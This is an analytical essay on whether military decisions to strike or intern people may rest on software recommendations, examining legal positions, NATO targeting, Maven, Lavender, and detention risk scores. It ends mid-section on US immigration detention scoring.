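# Should decisions to kill or detain rest on human judgement alone? Machine recommendations in military targeting and detention

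## What is being claimed, and where does the claim come from?

Armed forces use software to help them decide whom to attack and whom to detain. A program sorts through phone records, drone video and other data, and gives an officer a name, a location or a score that estimates how dangerous someone is. Lawyers, soldiers and humanitarian organisations disagree over how the officer may use this output. Some hold that only humans should decide to kill or detain someone, and that a machine's output should count as advice at most.

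*Predicting Enemies* (2018), by the law professor Ashley Deeks, is about the algorithms that American courts and police use to predict crime, and what would follow if the military adopted similar ones. In a short passage on public distrust of such tools, Deeks reports that some people think only humans, "exercising human capabilities", should restrain a person's liberty or take a life. She adds that these people would be sceptical of any machine's recommendation to do either. Deeks herself says that, at the very least, the military should decide not to base its decisions entirely on a predictive algorithm's recommendations.

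Deeks's own recommendation is much weaker than the strong view she reports. It would let the military use the algorithm, and even rely on it heavily, as long as something else also supported the decision. She wants the military to adopt this limit as policy, and does not argue in that passage that the law already requires it.

The source Deeks cites for the stronger view fits it badly, because it is about fully autonomous weapons, which would choose targets and fire on them with no human intervention. In *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban such weapons in advance. It objected that they would lack the human qualities that act as a check on the killing of civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm they did. Deeks is writing about software that makes recommendations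 to officers, who then have to decide, and she states that her article is not about more autonomy in weapons.

The 2012 objections do not apply to that case on their own. When an officer decides, someone capable of pity and doubt is present and can be put on trial. Objecting to the advice as well requires a further premise, that the officer's presence may make little difference because she cannot see how the software reached its answer, has no time to check it, or trusts it too readily. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how people behave with machines, which a case against weapons that need no officer cannot establish.

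### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Sari (2026), in a University of Exeter working paper on target selection, quotes a US Defense Department definition in almost the same words. One of his examples is Phalanx, a ship-defence system in service since 1980, which searches for threats, evaluates them, tracks them and fires with no operator input during the engagement. Weapons of this sort need not involve artificial intelligence at all. As ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out, existing air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple fixed rules. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect the victims of war and has a mandate under the law of war to do so.)

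A decision-support system analyses data and offers people information, predictions or recommendations, leaving the decision to them. The ICRC describes these systems as an extension of intelligence and surveillance tools, and puts "advice" in quotation marks when describing what they give. The debate is mostly about systems that single out a person, but some systems give advice that isn't about anyone in particular. Deeks mentions an algorithm that the US military deployed in 2006 to anticipate where insurgents in Iraq were planting bombs.

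The same program can serve in either role. Software that recognises a truck and marks it on an analyst's screen is decision support. If that software is connected to a missile so that recognising the truck triggers the launch, the ICRC considers it in effect an autonomous weapon.

Military writers often classify systems by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person gives the order. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts unsupervised. Decision support always has a human in the loop, but that human may be an officer who approves every name on a list without reading it. It therefore makes sense to call a recommendation advisory only if a person is free and able to reject it, and is expected to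 do so if it seems wrong. By this definition, a recommendation that arrives with ten seconds left to act on it is not advisory, even if it is officially labelled that way.

### What the law already asks of the officer

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties apply to every attack, whether or not software is used. Distinction means attacking only military targets, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution means a commander must take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians.

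Distinction is the hardest of these to apply when the enemy wears no uniform. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Deeks notes that lawyers still dispute whom that covers. A program that flags people is appealing here because its output suggests who a man is. The flag does not show who else is in the house or whether killing him is worth the risk to them, though some systems also estimate civilian harm.

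Internment is detention without criminal charge, for security reasons, in armed conflict. The Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects civilians in wartime, lets a state intern foreign civilians on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary", and civilians in territory it occupies only for "imperative reasons of security". But a state may hold captured enemy soldiers as prisoners of war until active hostilities end, without assessing whether each one is dangerous.

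### Three positions and one flagged man

Suppose an army occupies a city where armed fighters live among the population. Software analyses phone contacts and movements, flags a man as a fighter and gives him a score of 90 out of 100. He is at home. An officer can order a strike on the house, send soldiers to detain him, or leave him alone.

On the *human-only position*, decisions to kill or detain should not draw on machine recommendations at all. The officer has to ignore the flag or, better, never see it. If a patrol has watched the man carry a rocket launcher indoors, she may act on that. Read strictly, the position even forbids her to send a drone to watch the house because of the flag, since the machine would then have chosen who came under suspicion. Its supporters may not welcome the fact that it also excludes recommendations in a person's favour. If a neighbour with a grudge has denounced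 the man and the software rates him harmless, the officer must ignore that rating too. In a 2019 follow-up to her article, Deeks observed that a detention algorithm may well recommend release. A supporter could answer by excluding only recommendations that count against a person. This seems sensible, but it concedes that the machine may have some place in the decision.

The *not-the-main-basis position* is that a machine recommendation may inform the decision but may not be its main ground. Under this position, the officer may have the house watched because of the flag. If observers then see the man handing out weapons, she may act, because the main ground for her decision is what they saw. She may not order the strike based on the score and a neighbour's vague remark. A rough test is whether the evidence without the flag comes close to justifying the act. Two conscientious officers could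 disagree about how close it must come, and an investigator may later have little beyond the officer's word for which ground weighed most with her.

Deeks recommends the *not-the-sole-basis position*, which says that the decision may never rest entirely on a machine recommendation. The neighbour's remark might now be enough. The position rules out the case in which the officer sees the flag, knows nothing else about the man, and gives the order, even though a human was in the loop throughout. How much more it demands depends on what counts as a further basis for the decision. The officer might "confirm" the flag by opening the phone records and finding that the man did call the numbers the software had counted. She could catch a gross mistake that way, such as a phone that belongs to his brother, but if the data misled the software, they will probably mislead her too. Independent evidence,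 which comes from neither the machine nor the data it used, is a much better check. Without some requirement of that kind, an army could satisfy the position with almost anything.

Anyone who accepts the human-only position must also accept the other two, but someone can believe that a machine's recommendation should not be the sole basis for a decision and still think the human-only position absurd. So proof that targeting software sometimes spares civilians would count heavily against excluding it altogether, but would not refute Deeks's recommendation.

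### Who now holds which position

Since 2018 campaigners have addressed machine advice directly, including Human Rights Watch, which Deeks had cited on the subject. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva, is about software that supports decisions on the use of force, not about autonomous weapons. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as "the basis for targeting decisions". Here "the basis" could mean the only ground, the main ground or any ground.

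Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which other organisations and individuals also signed, goes further. The signatories ask states to halt the use of AI tools in military targeting, reject a "human in the loop" as a remedy, and insist that the decision to kill must never be reduced to accepting or rejecting an AI system's recommendation. This is close to the human-only position on killing, but the statement makes no separate demand about detention. Much of it, however, concerns the present state of the technology and its oversight, and the Human Rights Watch moratorium would likewise lift once states had met certain conditions. Someone who believes that only humans may ever take a life would have no reason to set such conditions.

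Guyot and Moyes (2026) come closest to the position that machine recommendations should not be the main basis for decisions to kill or detain. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement for the campaign group Article 36, they want states to stop using AI to generate target recommendations until new rules exist. They want those rules to prevent AI from serving as "the primary basis" for life and death decisions.

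The ICRC's demand concerns who decides, whereas the three positions concern what the decision rests on. *Outsourcing humanity* (Hackett and Comninos, 2025), written by two ICRC staff members about detention, sets out the organisation's view that humans must make the legal determinations even when AI supplies recommendations. An officer who approves the flag without reading it has still, on paper, made a human decision. The ICRC tries to prevent this by asking that the design and use of such systems leave combatants able to make the judgements the law expects of them. It does not ask armed forces to do without the advice.

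Meanwhile, the older dispute continues in much the same language. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, supports a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Its title leaves open whether an officer may look at a machine's recommendation.

### Why killing and detention belong together, and where they part

Deeks mentions liberty and life in the same sentence. Detention and killing are both grave uses of state power over a person who has usually had no say in the matter. The ICRC also groups them as decisions that have serious consequences for people's lives and fall under specific rules of humanitarian law. Deeks, drawing on the legal scholar Matthew Waxman, calls them closely intertwined because soldiers on a "capture or kill" raid need to know beforehand whether a man is an enemy fighter, and the answer exposes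 him to both. In the invented case, the same flag could lead to a missile strike or to detention.

The obvious difference between killing and detention is that a state can release a detainee. The Fourth Geneva Convention entitles an internee on the detaining state's own territory to have a court or board reconsider the case as soon as possible, and then at least twice a year. In occupied territory the review should come every six months if possible. Deeks explains that the treaties do not require periodic review in wars between a state and an armed group. The United States set up review boards for its detainees in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantanamo anyway. American forces held at least 150,000 people in the Afghan and Iraqi conflicts.

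Human rights law adds some protection. According to *Algorithmic Detention and International Human Rights Law* (2021), the UN Human Rights Committee has found that the ban on arbitrary detention holds even in a state of emergency.

Review corrects a mistake only if somebody can notice it, though, and mistaken detentions are harder to correct than they seem. A man who would never have attacked anyone can't show this while he is locked up, and a man who would have attacked can't be told apart from him. If the board reviewing a detainee's case consults the same score that put him there, it has no independent check on that score.

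Detention usually allows more time as well. Soldiers may have to seize a man at a checkpoint in seconds, and planners may study a target for several days before a strike, but the decision to keep holding someone can nearly always wait for another interview or a check on an alibi. An officer watching a fighter who is about to leave a building may not have time for further checks. Requiring independent evidence therefore takes a detaining power some staff and a few days, but it may cause an attacking force to lose its target.

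The two decisions also require different judgements. To strike the man lawfully, the officer must judge what he is or what he is doing, such as whether he is a member of an armed group or a civilian taking part in the fighting. To intern him, she must judge what he is likely to do if he stays free. A risk score is a forecast, so it is more directly relevant to internment. But a forecast is also harder to check by observation, because it concerns things the man has not yet done.

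Some of these differences support stricter rules for strikes, and others support stricter rules for detention. Because death is final, there is reason to restrict machine advice more tightly in strikes, where checking it is often hardest. Detention decisions are slower, which makes it easier to insist on other evidence and harder to excuse an authority that has not looked for any. Someone could consistently hold that decisions to kill should rest on human judgement alone, and that a machine recommendation may contribute to a decision to detain but not be its sole basis.

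## How does a machine's recommendation enter a decision to strike?

In the invented case, one officer saw one score and decided what to do. Real strikes usually involve many people, and software can influence them well before anyone orders an attack. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) describes NATO's targeting process, drawing on military doctrine, training exercises and talks with more than fifty practitioners. By her account, intelligence staff do about 85 to 90% of the work. A machine's recommendation will therefore usually reach the commander as part of the intelligence, after other people have worked on it.

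NATO doctrine divides the process into six phases, which overlap in practice. Forces defending themselves against a sudden attack skip most of them.

### The six phases of targeting

The first phase sets objectives. NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The commander turns these into specific tasks, with limits on collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). Software does little at this stage, and Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, consider AI support for it more an aspiration than a reality. But people make choices here, such as who counts as a member of the enemy's forces, that software may later apply thousands of times.

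In the second phase, staff find and nominate targets, and much of the new software is used for this work. Image-recognition programs mark vehicles and launchers in satellite and drone pictures. Other programs flag people whose behaviour resembles that of known suspects. Analysts then check that the intelligence about each target is correct ("vetting") and that the target is lawful and worth attacking ("validation"). The results go to a board with legal and political advisers, where the commander approves each target, rejects it, or suspends it because the intelligence is insufficient.

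Somebody has to choose the score above which a program flags a person. Lowering it from 90 to 80 gives analysts more names to review, even though the people added have done nothing new. The choice also affects what analysts never look at. They can remove a wrong name from the list, but they will probably not notice a clinic that the program failed to mark as one.

Some software at this stage protects civilians without recommending anyone for attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that American air planners have recently kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list and another works from an old copy, aircraft may bomb the building. A shared database would prevent this, and even people who think humans alone should decide whom to strike have no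 reason to forbid one.

The third phase matches weapons to targets and estimates the harm to civilians. When Ekelhof wrote, military planners already had a program called DCiDE for these estimates. Newer tools search more widely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes an application from the American data company Palantir that can scan reports and other documents for signs of civilians near a target. The commander still has to judge proportionality. In practice she will also compare the estimate with the limits set in the first phase, and a strike within them may get little further thought.

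In the fourth phase the commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units. Software could work out which aircraft should attack which targets and when, a task Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare to scheduling parcel deliveries. They doubt that it could reliably choose the weapons without experienced planners. American air planning allows 72 hours between the commander's guidance and the first flights, and the target list closes 36 hours before take-off. They want to shorten this process because commanders struggle to add dozens of new targets at short notice. The wait gives people a chance to notice that a family has moved into a targeted building, but a family can also move in after the list has closed.

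A crew or firing unit then carries out the attack. It has to find the target again, confirm it and follow it. Software can help by tracking a vehicle or a phone. The crew can still call off the strike, but it may know much less than the analysts about why the target is on the list.

In the last phase, assessment, programs can help estimate physical damage from pictures. Civilian deaths are harder to detect from the air, and Ekelhof notes that finding them may require people on the ground. If nobody investigates, a program that flagged the wrong man will keep flagging similar men.

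### Maven and the war against Iran

The best-known American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main contractor is Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each. A user can select a box, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result on one screen, where the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems. Maven also includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English. Such models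 can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but the evidence it offers is about speed and staffing. Its most striking figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop the system. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had the support of more than 2,000.

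That result comes from a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The exercises test whether a small staff can quickly find a target in an image and pass it to a gun crew. They are a poor test of whether the staff can tell a fighter from a civilian, because there are no civilians among the practice targets. It is also unclear whether "performance" in the claim means speed, volume or accuracy. The corps's deputy commander, General John Cogbill, was less impressed and gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

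Claims about Maven's speed have become stronger as others have repeated them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for the claim that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but that figure appears to be a ratio of staff numbers misreported as a ratio of time. Probasco also wrote that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to attack or dismiss a target. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Maven can already reach that number, citing the admiral then in charge of the programme's imagery work. Maven may well have improved that much in between. But if 20 people had to make 1,000 decisions an hour, with one person on each, they would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

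The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was Maven's largest test. Senior American officials said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to Vision of Humanity, more than 13,000 by 9 April. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could reduce work that had taken hours or even days to seconds.

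The software's contribution to those totals is less clear. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One (2026) objected to accounts that focus on the chatbot, since it is only one part of Maven. CSIS calls the first day's strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Cooper describes the assault as nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, when Maven did not exist. CSIS and Cooper may have been measuring different things.

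Staff may have examined many of the first day's thousand targets at length before the campaign began. Ekelhof explains that analysing an enemy's air defences or fuel supply can take months and should begin in peacetime. The later figures are more worrying. After three weeks the campaign settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to CSIS estimates in Al-Monitor (2026). An army that has used up its prepared targets has to find new ones while the fighting continues, and a fast recommendation is most likely to replace a slow check at that stage.

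On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from at least 157 to 175, most of them pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report that American investigators had found the United States responsible. Many people suspected AI, but Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* notes that later reporting points to outdated intelligence, rather than AI itself, as the probable cause. Software may still have played a part, because a program that ranks targets using outdated intelligence will rank them wrongly. Human planners using the same intelligence could have made the same mistake. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

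### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel used two decision-support systems in its campaign in Gaza. According to IEMed (2025), Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other fixed targets, while Lavender helps to build files on people. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, whose sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

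According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many features they shared with known militants. At one point its list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people. The officers put its accuracy at about 90%. If a tenth of the people on the list were there by mistake, that would be about 3,700 people. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt the list without checking why the machine had chosen a name or examining the underlying data. One officer, quoted in Longreads (2024), said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Fortune (2024), which summarised the report, could not verify the officers' account.

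Abraham's source, whom Airwars also quotes, said that he dealt with dozens of targets a day, which at 20 seconds each is less than an hour's work. He may have had other duties, but on these numbers a longer check was possible, and the army does not seem to have asked for one. Commentators nevertheless usually take the 20 seconds as proof that the machine produced names faster than people could check them.

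The Israeli military rejects much of this. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" (quoted in Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). It also denies using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. According to SpaceWar, a military spokesman told reporters that analysts must examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan likewise describe such tools as a very preliminary part of the process. In an online statement (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026), the military presents them as a way to make intelligence work more precise.

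The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Lavender may have had considerable influence even though it belonged to the intelligence phase, since nearly all the work of targeting takes place there if Ekelhof's estimate holds for Israel too. Its influence depends on how much the later steps added, and the military has not published the figures that would show this, such as how many flagged people its analysts cleared.

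Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. The military told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage, a reply that The Jerusalem Post repeats.

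The footnote is brief, leaves the wider controversy aside as beyond its scope, and gives no figure for how long the reviews actually took. If it is right, though, the fault lies less with a hurried officer than with the commander who decided how much certainty was enough. For a man with a score of 90, the outcome would then depend largely on whether the army had set its threshold at 85 or 95. Officers who spoke to the Guardian described something similar. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then flagged a wider range of people.

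Other critics focus on the data. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, points out that any such model will make errors and that nothing suggests the army had a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use.

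### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away, according to his family. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that her command had used image recognition to help identify the targets of the strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. In its letter of condolence, dated January 2025, it did not explain how the strike came about, and his brother says the family received no compensation.

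Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, and The Independent asked the military whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said that the command had no way of knowing whether this was one of the strikes that Moore had described. Both statements could be true, because the investigation may not have checked whether AI was used. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose the target.

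Marijan overstates the evidence in calling al-Rawi the first publicly known victim of a strike in which the use of AI was officially acknowledged. The military acknowledged using AI in that night's strikes in general, and it no longer stands by that acknowledgement for this one. Airwars also reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq, but this general figure is not evidence about the car. Even if Maven did pick out the car, the car may have been a lawful target. Al-Rawi would then have died because nobody saw him, or because somebody saw him and fired anyway, and the software need not have caused either error.

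Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, observe that outsiders can rarely tell what part such a system played in a particular use of force. Here the armed force that carried out the strike says it can't tell either. Without a record, nobody can check whether a strike rested on a recommendation alone, so even the position that a recommendation must not be the sole basis for a strike would be impossible to enforce. Keeping a record is feasible, since the American agency that runs much of Maven's image analysis already puts a standard label on intelligence reports that AI has produced.

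### When advice works like an autonomous weapon

Georgia Tech (2026) classes Gospel and Lavender as decision-support systems because people make the final decision, and the same goes for Maven. Blanchard and Bruun think the label can mislead, because a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if its operators passively approve whatever it recommends. They attribute passive approval to speed and to automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence would show it to be wrong.

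The Patriot air-defence system shows how little a machine's recommendation can differ in practice from a machine's decision. In manual mode the system selects an incoming target and the operator decides whether to fire, while in automatic mode it fires by itself. An operator who fires every time the system selects a target will produce almost the same results as automatic mode, only slightly later.

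Sheer volume can put targeting staff in the same position. Suppose a proper check of one flagged person takes half an hour and the software delivers 100 names a day. Checking them all would take one officer 50 hours, so she has to approve or reject most names unchecked, or leave them unread. If her superiors judge her by the number of targets she passes on, she will probably approve them. She still has the authority to refuse, but no time to find a reason to. Blanchard and Bruun see this danger in Gospel, which reportedly keeps the path from recommendation to attack as short as possible.

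Some differences remain even then. If the officer goes home with 60 names unread, she approves no strikes on those 60 people that night, whereas an autonomous weapon would not need her approval for each strike. She is also judging a particular man in a particular house, while the user of an autonomous weapon approves a type of target, an area and a period of time in advance, and may never know whom the weapon will hit. Other people usually handle a target between the recommendation and the strike, so one of them may catch an error that she missed.

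Decision-support systems can cover more people than autonomous weapons, which can attack only what they meet while active. A system like Lavender can assess almost everyone in a territory, and its output can affect where drones fly, whose phones analysts follow and which files reach the commander. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that such systems change the human role in a more complex and wide-ranging way than autonomous weapons do, because they influence human judgement itself.

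Armed forces can reduce the problem of volume without giving up the software. They could keep names off the target list until someone has had time to check them, and stop counting approved targets as a measure of success. They would then strike fewer targets and pass over some real ones.

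## How does a machine's recommendation enter a decision to detain?

Armed forces appear to use much less software to decide whom to detain than to decide whom to attack. Jelena Pejic, a former senior legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* (2025), published by West Point's Lieber Institute, that this is because military planners often treat detention as an afterthought and technology companies can earn far more from weapons. She found hardly any public record of military AI in wartime detention, apart from systems that identify people by their fingerprints, eyes or faces. The debate about military risk scores is therefore mostly about tools that may not exist yet. The best evidence comes from a civilian agency, the US immigration service, which in 2012 began scoring the people it arrests.

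### Whom an army may intern

An army may hold prisoners of war without judging how dangerous each one is, so it has little use for a risk score in their case.

With civilians, by contrast, an army has to judge each person individually, on his own conduct, because internment is the most severe measure of control that humanitarian law allows. A man's address or a relative's politics would hardly meet the Fourth Geneva Convention's tests of absolute necessity (article 42) or imperative reasons of security (article 78).

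The detaining power must also tell the detainee why it is holding him. Hackett and Comninos trace this duty to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and cite an older article by Pejic which says he must be told enough to challenge the decision immediately. On a state's own territory, the periodic reviews are meant to change the decision in his favour if circumstances permit (article 43), and in occupied territory he has a right of appeal (article 78). Pejic adds that the reviewing body must be independent and impartial, and the detainee should attend in person.

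The treaties give little guidance on whom a state may hold in a war against an armed group. Pejic maintains that civilians are owed an individual review in these wars too. Deeks describes how the United States used one set of tribunals at Guantanamo to decide whether a man was an enemy combatant, and separate boards to decide later whether he was still a threat. In Afghanistan, reviewers also had to consider a detainee's potential for rehabilitation and return to society. A forecast of a detainee's conduct would help the later boards and the reviewers in Afghanistan, but it would not help a tribunal decide whether he was an enemy combatant when soldiers captured him.

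### From the checkpoint to release

A score could influence detention at several points. Soldiers at a checkpoint might see that software has flagged a man and hold him for questioning. A few days later an officer must decide whether to intern him, and Deeks considers this decision the most obvious place for an algorithm. A board could consult an updated score every six months, and a commander with an overcrowded camp could use the scores to choose whom to release first. If the model treats an earlier arrest as a sign of danger, the checkpoint stop that the software prompted will raise the man's score at every later stage.

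Programmers would normally train such a model on records of former detainees that show whether each one fought after his release. An army has few such records at the start of a war. Deeks expects it to learn about tribal relations, neighbourhoods, loyalties and suspicious travel routes as it takes prisoners, and about what people do once it frees them. American forces in Iraq held and released tens of thousands of people between 2003 and 2009. She suggests that, with detailed and accurate records of them, an algorithm might have improved decisions about whom to hold.

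Those records would still have been very incomplete, because an army sees how a man behaves in freedom only if it frees him. If its boards released mainly old men and petty smugglers, the model would have learned little about the young men they kept. The recorded outcomes are also uncertain. A criminal conviction requires proof in court, whereas the claim that a former detainee "returned to the fight" may rest on an informer or an intercepted call. Lorna McGregor, writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog in 2019, quotes Deeks's own warning that nobody is likely to test military labels of "threat" and "non-threat" as rigorously as convictions.

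Detention can also change detainees. Deeks cites news reports that many who later joined the Islamic State had spent time in American custody in Iraq, and that some became radicals while detained. A model trained on data about these people might correctly learn that former detainees are dangerous, but this would not show that they were dangerous when they were first detained.

Some relevant facts are hard to turn into data, such as how committed a man is to his group or whether his family would talk him out of fighting. Programmers may use his contacts instead. Deeks illustrates the danger with an American policing program that rates people green, yellow or red. It could rate a pastor red for befriending young men with arrest records in order to help them. In an occupied city, the same could happen to a doctor or a mediator.

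### The portability trap

An army that lacks the data to build its own tool may be tempted to borrow one from the courts. But an algorithm designed for one social setting can mislead when people use it in another, a danger that Andrew Selbst and colleagues named the "portability trap" in a 2019 paper.

Tools that assess prisoners and defendants rely on records that soldiers usually lack. One parole tool that Deeks describes uses a prisoner's criminal history, schooling, job, finances, marriage and drinking, among other things. Researchers who built a bail model for New York had data on more than 500,000 defendants. Pejic points out that soldiers who detain a farmer abroad will usually find no police or court file on him, and would have to use intelligence reports and patterns of behaviour that may be much less reliable. Even if they had his complete life history, the same facts might mean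 something else. A steady job may make a burglar less likely to steal again, but it is weak evidence about whether a man hides weapons for an armed group.

Hackett and Comninos treat the change in legal setting as a second portability trap. Software that controls prisoners' movements in a high-security jail would be wrong for a prisoner-of-war camp, because captured soldiers are not being punished and should be able to move around much of the camp. Similarly, a score that justifies refusing bail may not meet the test of imperative security. Hackett and Comninos therefore want a new legal review whenever an army moves a tool to another purpose, population or type of conflict.

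They also propose "shadow testing", in which the software would run during a real operation without showing its output to anyone deciding a case. Experts would later compare its recommendations with what happened. This would test the software in conditions that military exercises cannot fully reproduce, while protecting detainees from an untested tool. But if a man stayed in detention, the experts could check a recommendation to hold him only against the opinion of the officers who held him.

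### The double black box

A "black box" is a system whose inner workings its users can't see. Deeks uses the term "double black box" for armed forces' use of hard-to-explain algorithms in operations that outsiders already struggle to oversee. Hackett and Comninos apply the idea to detainees. The officer may not understand why the software recommended interning someone, and the authorities may then withhold what they do know on grounds of military necessity and confidentiality.

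Telling an internee only that he is a security threat undermines his right to challenge the decision. Suppose the software counted calls from his brother's phone as his own. He may be the only person who can point out the mistake, but he can't do so unless he is told about the calls. Hackett and Comninos conclude that a system that can't give internees meaningful reasons is unlikely to comply with humanitarian law.

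A simple points system could avoid that objection, since an officer can see which facts raised the score. But an army might still keep the points secret so that fighters could not learn how to avoid scoring them, just as it may already refuse to name an informer. An opaque model makes review harder still. Board members with security clearance can question an intelligence officer about his informer, but nobody may be able to tell them why the model produced a score of 90 rather than 60.

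### What armies use, and where lawyers draw the line

Biometric databases are the only kind of detention software that armies are known to use widely. According to Pejic, coalition forces in Afghanistan recorded the fingerprints, irises and faces of almost nine million people. In Iraq, the American military enrolled about two million. Soldiers in Afghanistan checked detainees against watchlists and evidence of insurgent activity, and commanders used the results when deciding whom to hold or release.

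A biometric match identifies a man without predicting anything about him. If he shares a name with a wanted bomber, the match may show that he is someone else and get him released. If he is on the watchlist, the match is only as good as the information that put him there. The databases can also remain after the army that built them has left. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, they gained control of American-built databases and devices, and reports soon followed that their fighters were using them to find former security personnel and detain or execute them.

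Pejic knew of no publicly confirmed case in which an algorithm alone had decided a detention. It is unclear how often a score has contributed to one, and armed forces seldom publish this information. She argues that machines must never make "sole or final decisions" on liberty or life. An officer could technically meet this requirement by approving recommendations without reading them, but Pejic also demands human control over the output and says that a model should recommend detention only when its confidence is very high. This threshold would keep some harmless people from being detained but let some dangerous ones go free, and she accepts that armed forces would have to decide how many errors of each kind to tolerate.

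Hackett and Comninos want humans to make the legal determination, and stress above all that a determination to intern must be individual. McGregor and two co-authors reach a similar conclusion through human rights law. They argue that detention by algorithm alone would be unlawful, because algorithms find correlations across groups and cannot judge an individual case. Officers generalise from groups too, but they can also ask a person about his own case. McGregor doubts that an officer's presence is enough. The officer may not understand the score, or may fear being blamed if she releases someone against the recommendation and he then attacks. Others have told McGregor that soldiers are used to risk and will defer to the recommendation less than civilian judges would. She thinks armies should test this.

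Deeks is more hopeful. She considers it "quite possible" that careful use of detention algorithms would improve decisions about whom to hold or release, by avoiding human biases, helping officers follow legal standards and taking more of the available information into account. If officers overestimate danger, better decisions would mean earlier release for some detainees. No army has published results that would confirm that algorithms improve these decisions, but American officials once introduced a detention tool for much the same reasons.

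### The Risk Classification Assessment

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people whom the US government is trying to deport. Unless the law makes detention mandatory, its officers decide whether an arrested person is likely to abscond or to endanger others. Like an internment decision, this one involves no criminal charge and depends on a forecast. It is easier in some ways, because the officers work in their own country, often have police records, and can expect an immigration judge to review the case later.

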